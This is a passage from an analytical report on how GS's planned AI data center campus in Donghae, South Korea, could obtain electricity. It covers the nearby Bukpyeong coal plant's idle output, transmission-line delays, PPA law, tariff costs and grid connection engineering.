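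KEPCO and its contractors began ordering equipment before the agreement. In December 2024, LS Electric signed a contract to supply 40 converter transformers for 561 billion won (Asia Business Daily, *LS Electric to Supply Entire HVDC Conversion Equipment Worth 561 Billion KRW*). In June 2026, LS Cable & System won the cable work for the second stage, worth 146 billion won (Park 2026, *LS Cable wins Phase 2 of East Coast-Greater Seoul HVDC project*). With the main equipment on order, the second stage's opening date will depend largely on building and testing in Hanam. If that work takes two to three years from early 2027, the second stage would open in 2029 or 2030.

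KEPCO's record gives little reason to expect it sooner. In *발전소 지어도 ‘송전망 정체’⋯메가프로젝트 전력 공급 시험대*, 서 (2026) counts 283 line and substation projects behind schedule. Of 87 major projects in recent national plans whose deadlines had passed, 68 were late or unfinished. After removing duplicates, 서 counts 31 late projects with a combined delay of 1,454 months, or almost four years each. The delay at Dong-Seoul alone may cost 300 billion won a year.

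### How much of the campus the plant could supply

At full output all year, the Bukpyeong plant would make 10.4 TWh, 7.3 TWh more than it makes at 30 percent. The plant could therefore add an average of 0.83 GW to the country's supply, less than the 1.2 GW that phase one needs.

A coal plant also uses about 6 percent of its output to run its own pumps, fans and coal mills. That leaves 1.12 GW for customers when both units run at full power, and reduces the idle capacity to about 6.9 TWh a year, or an average of 0.78 GW. When one unit is out of service, the other can deliver 0.56 GW.

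The next table compares these figures with the stages of the campus. The 70 percent column allows for servers that are sometimes idle and halls that are not yet full. A shortfall is the power that other stations would have to supply at that moment, even if the Bukpyeong plant sent all its output to the campus.

| Stage | Energy a year at full draw | Energy a year at 70 percent | Shortfall at full draw, both units running | Shortfall at full draw, one unit out |
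|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block, 100 MW | 0.9 TWh | 0.6 TWh | None | None |
| Main site, 700 MW | 6.1 TWh | 4.3 TWh | None | 0.14 GW |
| Phase one, 1.2 GW | 10.5 TWh | 7.4 TWh | 0.08 GW | 0.64 GW |
| Full campus, 2.4 GW | 21.0 TWh | 14.7 TWh | 1.28 GW | 1.84 GW |

The first block, at 100 MW, would take about an eighth of the plant's idle output and less than a fifth of one unit's capacity. It is too small to be the plant's only load, because a large coal unit cannot run steadily at 100 MW and would have to send the rest of its output into the grid.

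At full draw, the 700 MW planned for the main site would use 6.1 TWh of the plant's 6.9 TWh of spare annual output, but no coal plant runs all year without stopping. If maintenance and faults limit the plant to 85 percent of its maximum output, the spare output falls to about 5.4 TWh, which is enough for the main site at 70 percent load but not at full draw. On days when the 80 percent dust cap applies, the plant can deliver about 0.9 GW, which still covers 700 MW if both units are working.

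The plant's unused capacity could not supply all of phase one. Even at 70 percent load, phase one would need 7.4 TWh a year, more than that capacity could generate in a year without outages. At full load, it would need slightly more than the plant's maximum annual output. If 1.2 GW refers to IT load and the site draws 1.44 GW from the grid, the shortfall with both units running grows to 0.32 GW. The plant could still match much of phase one's demand on paper if GS counted the 3.1 TWh the plant already produces, but other stations would then have to replace that electricity for its current customers.

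Outages are a harder problem than the yearly totals. A coal unit stops for several weeks of planned maintenance and sometimes fails without warning. During an outage, phase one at full draw would need more than half its power from outside Bukpyeong, and a tenant will not switch off half its GPUs for a month. Everything beyond the first block therefore depends on other generators and the lines that connect them to Donghae.

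### How much the other stations on the coast could add

Those generators are nearby. If the reactors run at 89 percent of capacity and the coal stations at 85 percent, the coast would generate 14.4 GW on average, or about 13.6 GW after the stations' own use. The lines out of the region carry 11 GW and local customers use perhaps 1 GW, which leaves about 1.6 GW.

This estimate implies that the coal stations as a group run at more than 60 percent of capacity, but Bukpyeong reportedly runs at 30 percent. The difference may arise because the lines usually carry less than 11 GW, because the other coal stations are ahead of Bukpyeong in the cost ranking, or because the 30 percent figure covers only a few bad months. If all the coal stations on the coast were running at 30 percent and could reach 85 percent, they could add about 4 GW.

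The surplus is probably between these two figures. Even the lower one would, on average, cover phase one at full draw, but the full 2.4 GW campus would fit only if the surplus is at least 1.5 times the lower estimate. Both estimates are annual averages, and the surplus shrinks when reactors are shut down for refuelling, so even phase one would at times reduce how much power the coast can send to Seoul.

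In September, *'송전제약 PPA' 동해 GS AI데이터센터 전력 해법 될까* (이, 2026) named large-scale power supply as the project's key problem. Gangwon Province has proposed supplying the campus in stages through the Donghae and Bukpyeong substations, and the article discusses a transmission-constraint PPA as a possible contract. Either arrangement would give the campus access to more than one power station.

### What happens to the surplus when the line opens

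If the December 2027 date holds, the first stage of the HVDC line will open about half a year before the first block. This stage would raise the capacity of the lines out of the coast from about 11 GW to as much as 15 GW. The stations there can deliver an average of 13.6 GW, of which about 1 GW stays on the coast. In most hours, only demand for Bukpyeong's power and the plant's place in the cost ranking would then limit its output. The gain may be smaller because operators also have to prepare for a failure of the new line, but the second stage would remove the rest of the bottleneck.

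This would not leave the campus short of power, because Donghae is at the sending end of the lines and its customers can draw on nearby stations before any power leaves for Seoul. As long as the lines are full, electricity used in Donghae comes from stations that would otherwise stand idle. Once the lines have room, each kilowatt-hour the campus uses could have gone to the capital region instead, where a gas-fired station will usually have to replace it. At full draw, phase one would use the equivalent of 30 percent of the first stage's 4 GW.

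The campus is the best new customer available to the Bukpyeong plant while the transmission lines are full. GS would have less reason to offer a tenant a low price if the lines had spare capacity, because the plant could then sell much more on the wholesale market. The surplus does not currently make electricity cheaper in Donghae because, as Chambers notes, Korea does not set separate wholesale prices for different places on the network. Won mentions that the Korea Power Exchange might introduce regional pricing. This would favour customers on the coast for as long as the bottleneck lasts.

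Each further delay to the HVDC line helps the campus, at least until the coastal power stations are fully used. If the line's first stage slips to 2029, the campus's first block could run for a year or more on capacity that would otherwise be idle. But data center leases run for ten years or longer, so it would be unwise to base one on a transmission shortage that KEPCO is spending 4.6 trillion won to end.

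### Who else wants the power

The capital region as a whole is the largest rival. It generates only 64.8 percent of the electricity it uses, according to 서, and Won expects that share to fall to about 50 percent in the long run. 서울신문 linked the dispute in Hanam directly to the power supply for the semiconductor cluster at Yongin, south of Seoul, where Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are building chip factories.

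Yongin's two complexes will require more than 14 GW by 2041, according to the Asia Business Daily's *KEPCO to Supply 3GW to 'Honam Semiconductor' from 2029*. That is almost six times the full Donghae campus's demand and more than the lines from the east coast can carry today. The Yongin area's present supply capacity is about 1.9 GW, Digital Today reports. The chip companies have brought forward the completion of their last factories there by 7 and 12 years.

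KEPCO signed supply agreements for Yongin on 12 August 2026. In the first step, by 2032, the larger of the two complexes relies on short lines nearby and three 1 GW gas-fired power stations inside the complex. KEPCO intends to increase the capacity of existing lines by 2035, and only after that would new lines bring power from the east coast and the central region. Digital Today gives 2036 as the target for a network of 345-kilovolt lines from the east coast and from Honam in the south-west, and doubts that KEPCO can meet it.

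On these dates, phase one would have several years before the new lines to Yongin start drawing power from the same stations. Phase two would have less time. GS hopes to finish it in 2030, around when the second stage of the HVDC line may open, and by then the whole capital region could be buying the coast's surplus power. No Korean rule reserves a particular power station's output for Yongin or Donghae, but Yongin has a signed supply agreement with KEPCO. The known plans for Donghae include no comparable agreement for 1.2 GW, let alone 2.4 GW.

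GS can cite the special grid law that the government considered using in Hanam. According to Chambers, the law also aims to give priority to using electricity where power stations produce it, and a data center beside a power station fits that aim better than a chip factory 150 km away. The coast will also have more power if two further reactors at Uljin, with a combined 2.8 GW, start up in 2032 and 2033 as planned. That is slightly more than the whole campus would draw, but the reactors would start up two or three years after GS wants phase two to be running.

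## How the campus could lawfully buy its electricity

No contract to supply the campus with electricity was public by the groundbreaking. Baxtel's claim of a direct supply from the Bukpyeong coal plant would mean that GS had already chosen a seller and a legal route, but nothing in the coverage that Voltgrid News reviewed supports the claim. The power permit for the first block probably allows the block to connect to the grid, but it does not show who will sell the electricity or at what price.

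Two signed documents concern the campus's power, but neither is a purchase contract. In the July agreement, Gangwon Province took responsibility for getting electricity to the site, although the province does not sell any. On 9 September, the province and KEPCO signed a memorandum to set up a working group and cooperate on permits, public acceptance and power lines for data centers, according to *Gangwon State, KEPCO to Expand Power Infrastructure for AI Data Center* (Kim, 2026). GS was not a party to the memorandum, and the article gives no capacity, price or delivery date. By contrast, KEPCO had agreed a month earlier to supply the planned chip factories in Honam with 3 GW from 2029 and more than 6 GW later, Asia Business Daily reported.

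### KEPCO's standard tariff

Shin & Kim's *제3자 PPA 고시 개정* (2023), a law firm's note on PPAs, treats direct sales from generators to customers as exceptions to the normal route through the wholesale market and KEPCO. A customer that uses none of the exceptions pays KEPCO's tariff. According to Chambers, KEPCO must have a justifiable reason to refuse to supply anyone. A lack of grid capacity would probably count as one.

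This is the simplest route for the first block. One contract covers every hour of the year, whichever power stations are running, and GS does not have to wait for a new rule or registration. The main cost of ordering too early is the demand charge, which is roughly 8,000 won per kilowatt a month for large high-voltage customers, or 9.6 billion won a year for 100 MW and 115 billion won for 1.2 GW. GS would owe this even if the servers were idle, so it has good reason to raise its contract power in steps.

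Buying at the tariff would also bring idle power stations on the coast into use, though not necessarily Bukpyeong, and KEPCO would keep the difference between the wholesale price and the tariff. With a PPA, Bukpyeong would be sure of the sale, and the plant and the campus could share that difference.

### Direct PPAs for renewable power

The best-established exception covers only renewable energy. *A Study on a Korea-Specific Nuclear PPA Model* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) dates the scheme to 2021 and lists six eligible sources: solar, wind, hydro, marine, geothermal and bioenergy. The generator must have a capacity above 1 MW, and the customer must have a demand above 300 kW. Shin & Kim explain that the ministry's 2022 notice lets several small plants combine their capacities to reach the minimum. The seller guarantees a yearly volume, and the customer must take everything the seller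 delivers in each hour. KEPCO can also act as intermediary, an arrangement Korean law calls a third-party PPA.

The campus would easily qualify as a customer, but the coal plant and the reactors at Uljin do not qualify as sellers. A GS affiliate does sell wind power this way. Asia Business Daily's *GS Wind Power Signs Onshore Wind PPA Supply Agreement with Naver* reports a 25-year contract for about 180 gigawatt-hours a year from a wind farm in Yeongyang, due to open in 2028, and describes it as the country's largest onshore wind PPA. Matching a year's use at full draw would take nearly five contracts of that size for the first block and 58 for phase one. Even then, the campus would depend on KEPCO when there is little wind.

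Renewable PPAs could therefore supply part of the campus's energy and help a tenant meet a climate target, but they could not power phase one on their own by 2029. Chambers reports that the government plans to ease the rules for such contracts and create a brokerage market for them. This would make it easier to combine many wind and solar farms.

### The transmission-constraint PPA

Another exception seems to fit Bukpyeong closely. An amendment to the Electric Utility Act, in force since 7 August 2024, lets a generator in an area with a transmission constraint sell to a neighbouring customer outside the wholesale market. Shin & Kim's *계통 포화 지역의 계통관리변전소 지정·시행에 따른 영향* (2024) describes this electricity as power the generator could not deliver to the market because of the constraint.

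The more detailed conditions below come from the industry ministry's 2024 draft enforcement rule. The final text may differ, and responsibility for electricity has since moved to the climate ministry.

| Matter | Condition in the law or draft rule | Position at Donghae |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and area | A transmission constraint makes it hard to use the plant to best effect | Bukpyeong fits while the bottleneck lasts |
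| Fuel | The draft names none | Coal appears to qualify |
| Customer | A new facility in an area adjacent to the plant | The campus is new and in the same city, but the draft sets no distance |
| Registration | The seller registers with the Korea Power Exchange | No report of a registration |
| Metering | Meters that meet the market's rules, with hourly data shared among the seller, the exchange and KEPCO | Needs an arrangement with both bodies |
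| Fairness | No excessive gain or loss for any party and no undue burden on other customers | Buyer and seller would both be GS affiliates |
| Everything else | A ministry notice | Depends on the notice's terms |

The law allows the sale to bypass KEPCO, but the electricity would probably still cross KEPCO's equipment, because GS has designed its cable to start at the Bukpyeong substation, not at the power station. The draft sets no network charge for such a sale. However, customers with renewable PPAs pay such a charge, and the fairness condition makes it unlikely that GS could use KEPCO's substation and lines for free.

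The draft also has no rule on shortfalls. According to Shin & Kim, the draft rules the ministry published in September 2024 for direct sales in special energy zones provide for the customer to sign a supply contract with KEPCO as well. The hourly data in the table suggest a similar arrangement here, in which KEPCO would sell the campus any electricity the plant fails to deliver each hour. GS would then pay KEPCO to be ready to supply most or all of the campus's demand.

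The largest legal risk is that Bukpyeong may lose the right to sell to the campus when the constraint ends. The ministry could require a constraint to exist only at registration, throughout the contract, or in every hour of delivery. On the strictest reading, Bukpyeong could sell to the campus only while the lines were full. The first stage of the HVDC line is due before the first block, so much of the constraint could disappear before GS has any servers to supply.

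KEPCO has treated the east coast's shortage as temporary for some time. In May 2024 it listed 25 substations there as saturated, according to Shin & Kim, which expected new power stations to be able to connect to them from July 2026. In Honam the date was January 2032. The east coast line has since been delayed by a year and a half, but a lender would still want the ministry to confirm in writing that a PPA signed now would remain valid after the line opens.

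The route appears to be unused so far. Shin & Kim noted in September 2024 that the detailed rules were still missing. 비즈한국's *Why Can't Korea Utilize 'PPAs' to Solve AI-Era Power Supply Needs?* reports that a data center official complained at the National Assembly forum in January 2026 that PPAs in Gangwon were impossible because the authorities had issued no notices. The remark appears in a passage on special energy zones, so it may not refer to the transmission-constraint PPA.

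On 6 September, a headline by 이 asked whether a transmission-constraint PPA might solve Donghae's power problem. Gangwon and KEPCO signed their memorandum three days later, and Kim's account of it mentions grid expansion but no PPA. It is unclear whether GS has asked the ministry for such a contract.

### Special energy zones and own generation

A law on distributed energy, meaning electricity made near where people use it, has allowed direct sales inside designated zones since June 2024. Both the seller's generating equipment and the customer must be in the zone. None of the reports on the campus mentions such a zone in Donghae.

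At 1,190 MW, the Bukpyeong plant is also far too large to count as distributed energy. Shin & Kim explain that the term generally covers plants of up to 40 MW. The limit rises to 500 MW for plants that supply heat as well as electricity, if they connect to a large enough substation over a line of no more than 15 km.

GS could build a gas-fired heat and power station within the 500 MW limit, and it might supply most of the main site's electricity. The station would need the zone, a gas supply, several years of construction and an outside buyer for its heat, because the campus will already have more heat than it can use. The contracts are also untested. 비즈한국 reported in January that no one had yet signed one because the ministry had not issued the necessary notices.

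A company can also generate its own electricity on its side of KEPCO's meter, as Korean steelworks and refineries have long done. Being next door and having a related owner does not qualify the Bukpyeong plant, because GS Donghae Electric Power is a separate company that generates for the wholesale market. GS AI Infra could try to take over the plant, but it would have to negotiate with Korea East-West Power, which co-owns it. The climate ministry would also have to approve the transfer, which typically takes more than two months, according to Chambers. Even then, GS would have to show that a plant of this size could serve the campus privately while selling the rest of its output to the grid.

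New generating equipment on the campus would avoid the ownership problem. Solar panels covering all 264,000 square metres of the main site would have a capacity of about 50 MW but an average output of about 8 MW, just over 1 percent of what 700 MW of data halls could draw. Gas engines or fuel cells could supply the first block, but probably at a higher price than KEPCO's, and they would leave the coal plant as idle as before.

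### What a kilowatt-hour would cost

In October 2024, KEPCO raised its average price for large industrial customers to about 183 won per kilowatt-hour. KEPCO may instead bill the campus under its general-service tariff, which costs large users a similar amount. The campus's actual price would depend on its voltage and on how much it used at night, when electricity is cheaper.

A transmission-constraint PPA has no published price, so the comparison below assumes that Bukpyeong charges 130 won per kilowatt-hour, which is within the range of average wholesale prices in recent years. It also assumes that the campus pays another 15 won per kilowatt-hour for network use, losses and the services that keep the grid stable. The plant is assumed to supply 90 percent of the campus's energy and KEPCO the other 10 percent, with GS keeping a KEPCO contract for the full 100 MW as backup. The demand charge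 of 8,000 won per kilowatt each month comes to 11 won per kilowatt-hour when the load is constant, which leaves 172 won of the KEPCO price for energy.

| Cost per kilowatt-hour used | KEPCO tariff | Transmission-constraint PPA |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from Bukpyeong (90 percent at 130 won) | None | 117 won |
| Network and system charges (90 percent at 15 won) | Included in the tariff | 13.5 won |
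| Energy from KEPCO | 172 won | 17 won |
| KEPCO demand charge | 11 won | 11 won |
| Total | 183 won | 159 won |
| First block, per year at full draw | 160 billion won | 139 billion won |

The PPA would save 24 won per kilowatt-hour, or 21 billion won a year for the first block. It would stop saving money if Bukpyeong charged more than about 157 won. The plant could profitably charge much less than 130 won for electricity it cannot otherwise sell, because generating it costs little more than the coal. But after the HVDC line opens, the plant will have other buyers and a better bargaining position.

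Renewable power would save less, if it saved anything. Price ceilings in recent government auctions were around 155 won for solar and 165 won for onshore wind, before network charges. That fits 비즈한국's report that KEPCO's tariff is often still cheaper for data centers.

The saving is also small compared with the cost of the chips. At GS's upper estimate, the equipment for 100 MW would cost about 3.75 trillion won, or more than 60 billion won a month over five years. Leaving finished servers idle for a month while waiting for a PPA would therefore cost as much as the PPA could save in nearly three years. GS would do better to start the first block on KEPCO's tariff and negotiate a PPA later, as long as it can still switch under the rule that the customer must be a new facility.

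### A cheaper tariff outside the capital region

KEPCO charges the same industrial rates in Donghae as in Seoul, but the government wants to change this. The idea goes back to the distributed energy law, which the National Assembly passed in 2023 by 190 votes to five. Asia Business Daily's *Although the 'Bunsan Energy Act' Passed... Power Demand Distribution Still a Challenge* describes a regional imbalance in which Busan generated 192 percent of the electricity it used and Seoul only 11 percent.

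By October 2026 the government was working on regional industrial tariffs together with regional wholesale prices. The wholesale prices would use locational marginal pricing, which sets the price at each place by the cost of supplying one more unit there, so prices fall where full lines keep cheap electricity from being sent elsewhere. Lines to the capital region are congested for more than 60 percent of the year, according to *수도권 '전기길' 1년 중 60% 꽉 막혔다···AI 전력수요에 '송전망 대란' 우려* (신, 2026).

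The only figure so far is an estimate of private generators' potential losses. If the wholesale price outside the capital region fell by 10.6 won per kilowatt-hour, 17 of these companies would together lose 660 billion won in revenue a year, according to 고 (2026), *지방 전기료 낮추자 민간발전사 '불똥'···매출 6600억 하락 우려*. This scenario uses Korea Power Exchange data, and KEPCO might not pass the whole reduction on to customers.

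If it did, the tariff in the example would fall to about 172 won. The first block would save 9 billion won a year, a little under half of what the PPA would save, and GS would not need a special contract. Phase one would save 111 billion won. The Bukpyeong plant, if it still ran at 30 percent, would lose up to 33 billion won in revenue. GS would gain on balance only if it kept enough of the campus's saving, but a tenant that pays its own electricity bill would get most of it.

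고 reports that the government is considering financial support alongside the new prices and that there are calls for transitional measures for existing power stations. Bukpyeong's owners will have an interest in both. Until the government announces a rate and a starting date, GS cannot offer a tenant a regional discount.

### The dispute over wider PPAs

Many in the data center industry want the law to allow PPAs with any nearby power station. Park Jong-bae, the Konkuk University professor who advised building outside Seoul, argued at the January forum that such contracts would reduce the need for new transmission lines. Digital Today and Asia Business Daily report that he also called for much lower network fees and for regional tariffs. Cho Dae-geun, the law-firm adviser, proposed contracts that combine renewable power with other carbon-free sources. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, has gone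 further and suggested building data centers and power stations together, according to Financial News' *From Trump–Chey Tae-won ‘data center + power plant’ push to Korea’s special act* (2026).

Lee Hae-min's bill for an AI data center law included direct electricity sales to data centers outside the capital region where the grid had room, 비즈한국 reported. The AI Data Center Special Act followed in June, but no report on Donghae cites it as a legal basis for buying power. In July Ko Dong-jin, an opposition lawmaker and former head of Samsung Electronics, introduced a bill to let nuclear operators sell directly to chip and AI companies, according to *고동진 의원 "원전 PPA 허용"…반도체·AI 기업 전력공급 지원법 발의* (신, 2026). If the bill passed, the reactors at Uljin could become a supplier for Donghae, with far lower emissions than Bukpyeong.

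Price stability is a better argument for a PPA at Donghae than faster supply or the use of idle plants, which supporters cite. A PPA could fix a price for the length of a lease, whereas a tenant signing for ten years or more under KEPCO's tariff has no protection against further increases. The October 2024 increase alone raised large industrial customers' rates by about 10 percent. A coal plant's owner might still insist on passing on changes in fuel costs. The other two arguments are not very strong at Donghae because the campus needs the same cable, substation capacity and grid review whoever sells the electricity, and new demand on the coast will use idle stations under KEPCO's tariff too.

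비즈한국 reports that the energy authorities have been cautious about expanding PPAs because large data centers might switch from KEPCO to cheaper power, leaving other customers to pay for the grid. Critics call this cherry-picking. Lee and colleagues, who work at the state's nuclear research institute and favour nuclear PPAs, also warn that a few large firms could take most of the benefit of cheap generation while the public paid higher tariffs.

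In the worked example, KEPCO would forgo the 24 won per kilowatt-hour that the campus saved, assuming it would otherwise have bought the power for 130 won. For phase one at full draw, that is about 255 billion won a year, or less than half a won per kilowatt-hour of KEPCO's national sales, which households would barely notice. But Voltgrid News cites a government plan for 18.4 GW of data center capacity by 2035. If all of it ran at full draw and bought power on the same terms, KEPCO would forgo nearly 4 trillion won a year, or about 7 won for every kilowatt-hour it now sells.

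Whether that counts as shifting costs depends on the comparison. If GS paid fully for its use of the network and for backup, other customers would be no worse off than before the campus existed. They would only miss the contribution the campus would have made as an ordinary KEPCO customer. The draft rule is limited to new facilities, so existing factories could not use it to leave KEPCO and take their contributions with them.

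The objection about benefits to one corporate group applies more directly to Donghae because GS affiliates would be on both sides of the contract. A low price would help the campus attract tenants but reduce the plant's income, and Korea East-West Power, which KEPCO owns, would bear part of that loss as a shareholder. A high price would favour the plant, but GS would have to find a tenant willing to pay it. The ministry would therefore have reason to examine the price even if both companies were content with it.

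Lee and colleagues suggest returning part of the gap between the contract price and the market price to the public, through an energy welfare fund or payments for modernising the grid. They designed this for nuclear power, but it could work for Bukpyeong too. If GS contributed half of the saving in the example, the first block would still save about 11 billion won a year.

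## The physical connection to the grid and backup supply

KEPCO and GS have to build the equipment that delivers the campus's electricity, no matter who sells it or how close the nearest power station is. The Bukpyeong coal plant and Samcheok Blue, another coal station on the same coast, have at times stopped generating because they could not send their power out, according to Asia Business Daily's *Donghaean-Metropolitan Transmission Line "Terminus"*. The campus could have the opposite problem, with finished servers and idle power stations nearby but no adequate line to bring the power in.

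### From the power station to the servers

Power from Bukpyeong's generators reaches the servers through the plant's transformers, a transmission line, a KEPCO substation, a cable and the campus's own transformers. The part with the lowest capacity limits how much power the campus can receive. If the cable can carry only 100 MW, the campus can receive at most 100 MW, however much the plant could generate.

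The campus also needs the wider grid because supply and demand have to match from second to second. A coal unit can change its output by perhaps 2 percent of capacity a minute, or about 12 MW for each of Bukpyeong's two units. If a large training run stopped and demand at the 700 MW main site fell by 30 percent, the load would drop by 210 MW within a second or so, and the two units would need almost nine minutes to match it. If they supplied the campus alone, the turbines would speed up and shut down. On the national grid, dozens of power stations share the adjustment, and 210 MW is about 0.3 percent of average demand.

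### Two substations and one underground line

Gangwon Province has proposed supplying the campus in stages from KEPCO's Donghae and Bukpyeong substations, as 이 reported in September. It is not publicly clear which stage would use which substation, at what voltage or from what date.

The campus will most likely connect to the Bukpyeong substation first, because GS has designed its underground line from there. Bukpyeong is probably a 154-kilovolt (kV) substation, the usual kind for a town and its factories. Donghae is a 345 kV substation, according to *345kV 신제천~동해 송전선로 철탑도괴 긴급 복구* (신, 2013), a KEPCO manager's account of a nearby line failure, so it is the better candidate for the larger blocks due by 2029.

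For the first block, KEPCO would need a free connection point at Bukpyeong, with its own circuit breakers to disconnect a faulty cable, and enough capacity on the lines that feed the substation. The later blocks would need new connection points at the Donghae substation, a much larger line and a 345 kV substation on the campus. If GS took all of phase one at 154 kV instead, KEPCO would probably have to enlarge the Donghae substation. The standard Korean transformer between 345 and 154 kV handles about 500 MW, so phase one would need the equivalent of three, plus a fourth in reserve.

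장 reports that the underground line detours around the Bukpyeong five-day market but does not mention any objections from residents to the first route. They would have had reason to object, because laying a high-voltage cable means digging up streets for months, and the market depends on those streets every fifth day. The detour probably makes the line longer and more expensive. 장 gives no length, voltage or number of circuits, and describes the new route as part of the design, not as construction under way.

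Nobody can design a line to the other 500 MW of phase one until GS says where the additional land is.

### Voltage, current and the number of circuits

KEPCO's supply terms set the voltage by contract power:

| Contract power | Standard supply voltage |
|---|---|
| Below 1 MW | 220 or 380 volts |
| 1 to 10 MW | 22.9 kV |
| Above 10 MW, up to 400 MW | 154 kV |
| Above 400 MW | 345 kV or higher |

The first block should therefore connect at 154 kV. The 700 MW main site and the 500 MW site both exceed the 400 MW limit and would normally connect at 345 kV. GS could start at 154 kV and move to 345 kV as it adds blocks, but it would then need two sets of cables and transformers. Separate contracts might keep each tenant under the limit if KEPCO agreed to treat the tenants as different customers.

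High voltage matters because it reduces the current, and current is what heats a cable. Large users take alternating current on three conductors, for which the current is the power divided by the voltage and by the square root of three (about 1.73):

100,000 kW ÷ (1.73 × 154 kV) = about 375 amperes

1,200,000 kW ÷ (1.73 × 345 kV) = about 2,000 amperes

Phase one would draw twelve times as much power as the first block but only a little over five times the current. At 154 kV, phase one would need 4,500 amperes.

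The heat in a conductor rises with the square of the current, and the soil around a buried cable carries heat away slowly. A large underground circuit, which has three cables, can carry roughly 1,000 to 1,500 amperes. The table uses 1,200.

| Load | Voltage | Current | Circuits to carry it | Circuits with one in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block, 100 MW | 154 kV | 375 A | 1 | 2 |
| Main site, 700 MW | 154 kV | 2,620 A | 3 | 4 |
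| Main site, 700 MW | 345 kV | 1,170 A | 1, with almost no margin | 2 |
| Phase one, 1.2 GW | 154 kV | 4,500 A | 4 | 5 |
| Phase one, 1.2 GW | 345 kV | 2,010 A | 2 | 3 |
| Full campus, 2.4 GW | 345 kV | 4,020 A | 4 | 5 |

Three 345 kV circuits would be enough for phase one if it were all on a single site. With two sites, each needs its own reserve circuit, bringing the total to four. If GS's 1.2 GW refers to IT load and the campus draws 1.44 GW from the grid, the current rises to about 2,410 amperes, slightly more than two such circuits can carry.

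### What KEPCO has agreed to do

The memorandum of 9 September between Gangwon and KEPCO is the only public agreement with the utility about this connection. Governor Woo Sang-ho and KEPCO's president, Kim Dong-cheol, signed it. According to Kim, it covers the national backbone grid as well as power lines for data centers. KEPCO also said it planned to expand the grid proactively and apply the principle that electricity should be used where it is generated.

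None of this obliges KEPCO to supply the campus, and the account of the memorandum includes no specific substation, line or budget. Gangwon still believes it is well placed to obtain large-scale power infrastructure and intends to use the agreement to attract other data centers, which could compete with GS for the same substations.

The Gangwon document is vaguer than two of KEPCO's other agreements, probably because KEPCO had not yet settled what to build. In October 2024, KEPCO signed a memorandum with South Jeolla Province and the developer BS Industry for a data center park at Haenam, in the far south-west. KEPCO is to build a 154 kV substation and transmission lines there, and the province is to speed up the paperwork, according to Asia Business Daily's *BS Industry Signs MOU with Jeonnam Province and KEPCO*. KEPCO's August 2026 agreement to supply the Honam chip factories came with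 plans for two substations, Asia Business Daily reported.

Later reports fit that explanation. 함 reports that Woo visited the site on 29 September to check on an early start to the power and water works, which implies that the works had not begun. On 20 October, less than six weeks before the groundbreaking, 이데일리 reported that the government was reviewing the site's power and water supply.

### Who pays, and how long the work takes

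A Korean customer connected at 154 kV or above generally pays for the line and equipment that serve it alone. KEPCO pays to strengthen the shared network and recovers the cost from all its customers through the tariff. GS should therefore expect to pay for the underground line and for everything on its own land. It is less clear who would pay for new transformers at the Donghae substation, because they would belong to the shared network but serve mainly one customer. A customer can also pay to settle a dispute over a route. In 2019, after about five years of local opposition, Samsung Electronics agreed to pay for a tunnel for part of the 345 kV line to its Pyeongtaek chip factory.

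GS has published no cost for the connection. The nearest comparison is an 80 MW data center in Gyeonggi, for which Gaon Cable is to supply and install underground transmission lines worth "hundreds of billions of won", according to Herald Business' *No. 1 in domestic medium-voltage cable market*. That figure looks high, because even 200 billion won would be 2.5 billion won per megawatt, a fifth of what GS expects to spend per megawatt on construction at Donghae. The English article may have mistranslated a Korean phrase meaning "tens of billions". The price of a cable also depends more on its length and the streets it runs under than on its capacity.

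Korea has a poor record of building long overhead lines on time. KEPCO began the 345 kV line between North Dangjin and Shin Tangjeong, in the west of the country, in 2003. It was due in 2012, but KEPCO finished it in December 2024, according to S&P Global (2026). In January 2025 KEPCO was still choosing the route of a 60 km line from Sinwonju to Dongyongin, which is to have about 130 towers and is planned for 2032, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Electric Power Corporation to Promote Construction of 345kV Sinwonju~Dongyongin Transmission Line*. A dispute over a single substation can also delay a line, as the one in Hanam did for 18 months, Asia Business Daily reported.

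The Donghae connection should be much quicker because it needs no transmission towers across several counties and the city government wants the campus. Engineers can usually lay a few kilometres of 154 kV cable within about a year of getting the permits. The 345 kV connection for the later blocks has a greater risk of delay, because large transformers and switchgear can take two years or more to arrive and KEPCO may have to rebuild part of a working substation.

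### If a cable or a substation fails

A data center needs at least two ways to receive power, and they should not be able to fail together. Two circuits in the same trench are of limited use because one excavator can cut both. 신 describes a line failure with a similar cause. On 23 August 2012, a cement quarry collapsed and set off a landslide that destroyed one tower on the 97.5 km line between the Donghae and Sinjecheon substations. The line had a capacity of 4,300 MW but ran on a single row of towers, and protective equipment at both ends switched it off immediately. It had been carrying 566 MW, nearly half of what phase one would draw.

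GS has already built a better arrangement at its smaller, 40 MW data center in Anyang, south of Seoul. Two substations 3 km away supply the center, and either can take over if the other fails, according to Asia Business Daily's *GS Construction's 10th Data Center*. The Gyeonggi center that Gaon Cable is connecting will also have a main and a backup supply.

The plan for the Donghae campus also includes two substations, but using them to supply the campus in stages would not by itself provide backup. If the Bukpyeong substation served the first block and the Donghae substation the rest, neither could replace the other without spare capacity and a cable between the two parts of the campus. Bukpyeong could replace 100 MW of supply from Donghae but is unlikely to be able to replace 1,100 MW. Bukpyeong may also receive much of its own power through Donghae, in which case a serious fault at Donghae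 could affect both.

When all outside supply fails, the batteries in the uninterruptible power supply take over at once, and diesel generators normally start within about 15 seconds. Operators often install enough batteries for around five minutes, in case a generator fails to start on the first attempt. That means about 8 megawatt-hours of storage for the first block and 100 megawatt-hours for phase one.

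Generators are bulkier. The first block would need 34 generators of 3 MW each, plus a few spares, and phase one would need about 400. Without the grid, the first block would burn roughly 26,000 litres of diesel an hour, or about 620,000 litres a day. Phase one would burn about 7.5 million litres a day, enough to fill some 250 road tankers.

A tenant may not want to pay for all of that. Model-training software saves its progress at intervals, so after a power cut it has to restart and repeat the work done since the last save. A service that answers users' requests stops working altogether. GS could provide full generator backup for these services and, for training, only enough battery power to save the job and shut down safely. It has not said how much backup it will install, and the amount will probably depend on the first large lease.

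### Sudden changes in demand

Training also causes problems during normal operation. Thousands of GPUs calculate in step, pause to exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls with each cycle, often within seconds. A 30 percent swing would be 30 MW for the first block and 360 MW for phase one. Swings of that size can disturb other customers' voltage. They can also strain the shafts of nearby turbines if their frequency matches one at which a shaft naturally twists, so engineers would have to check this for a campus close to several large power stations.

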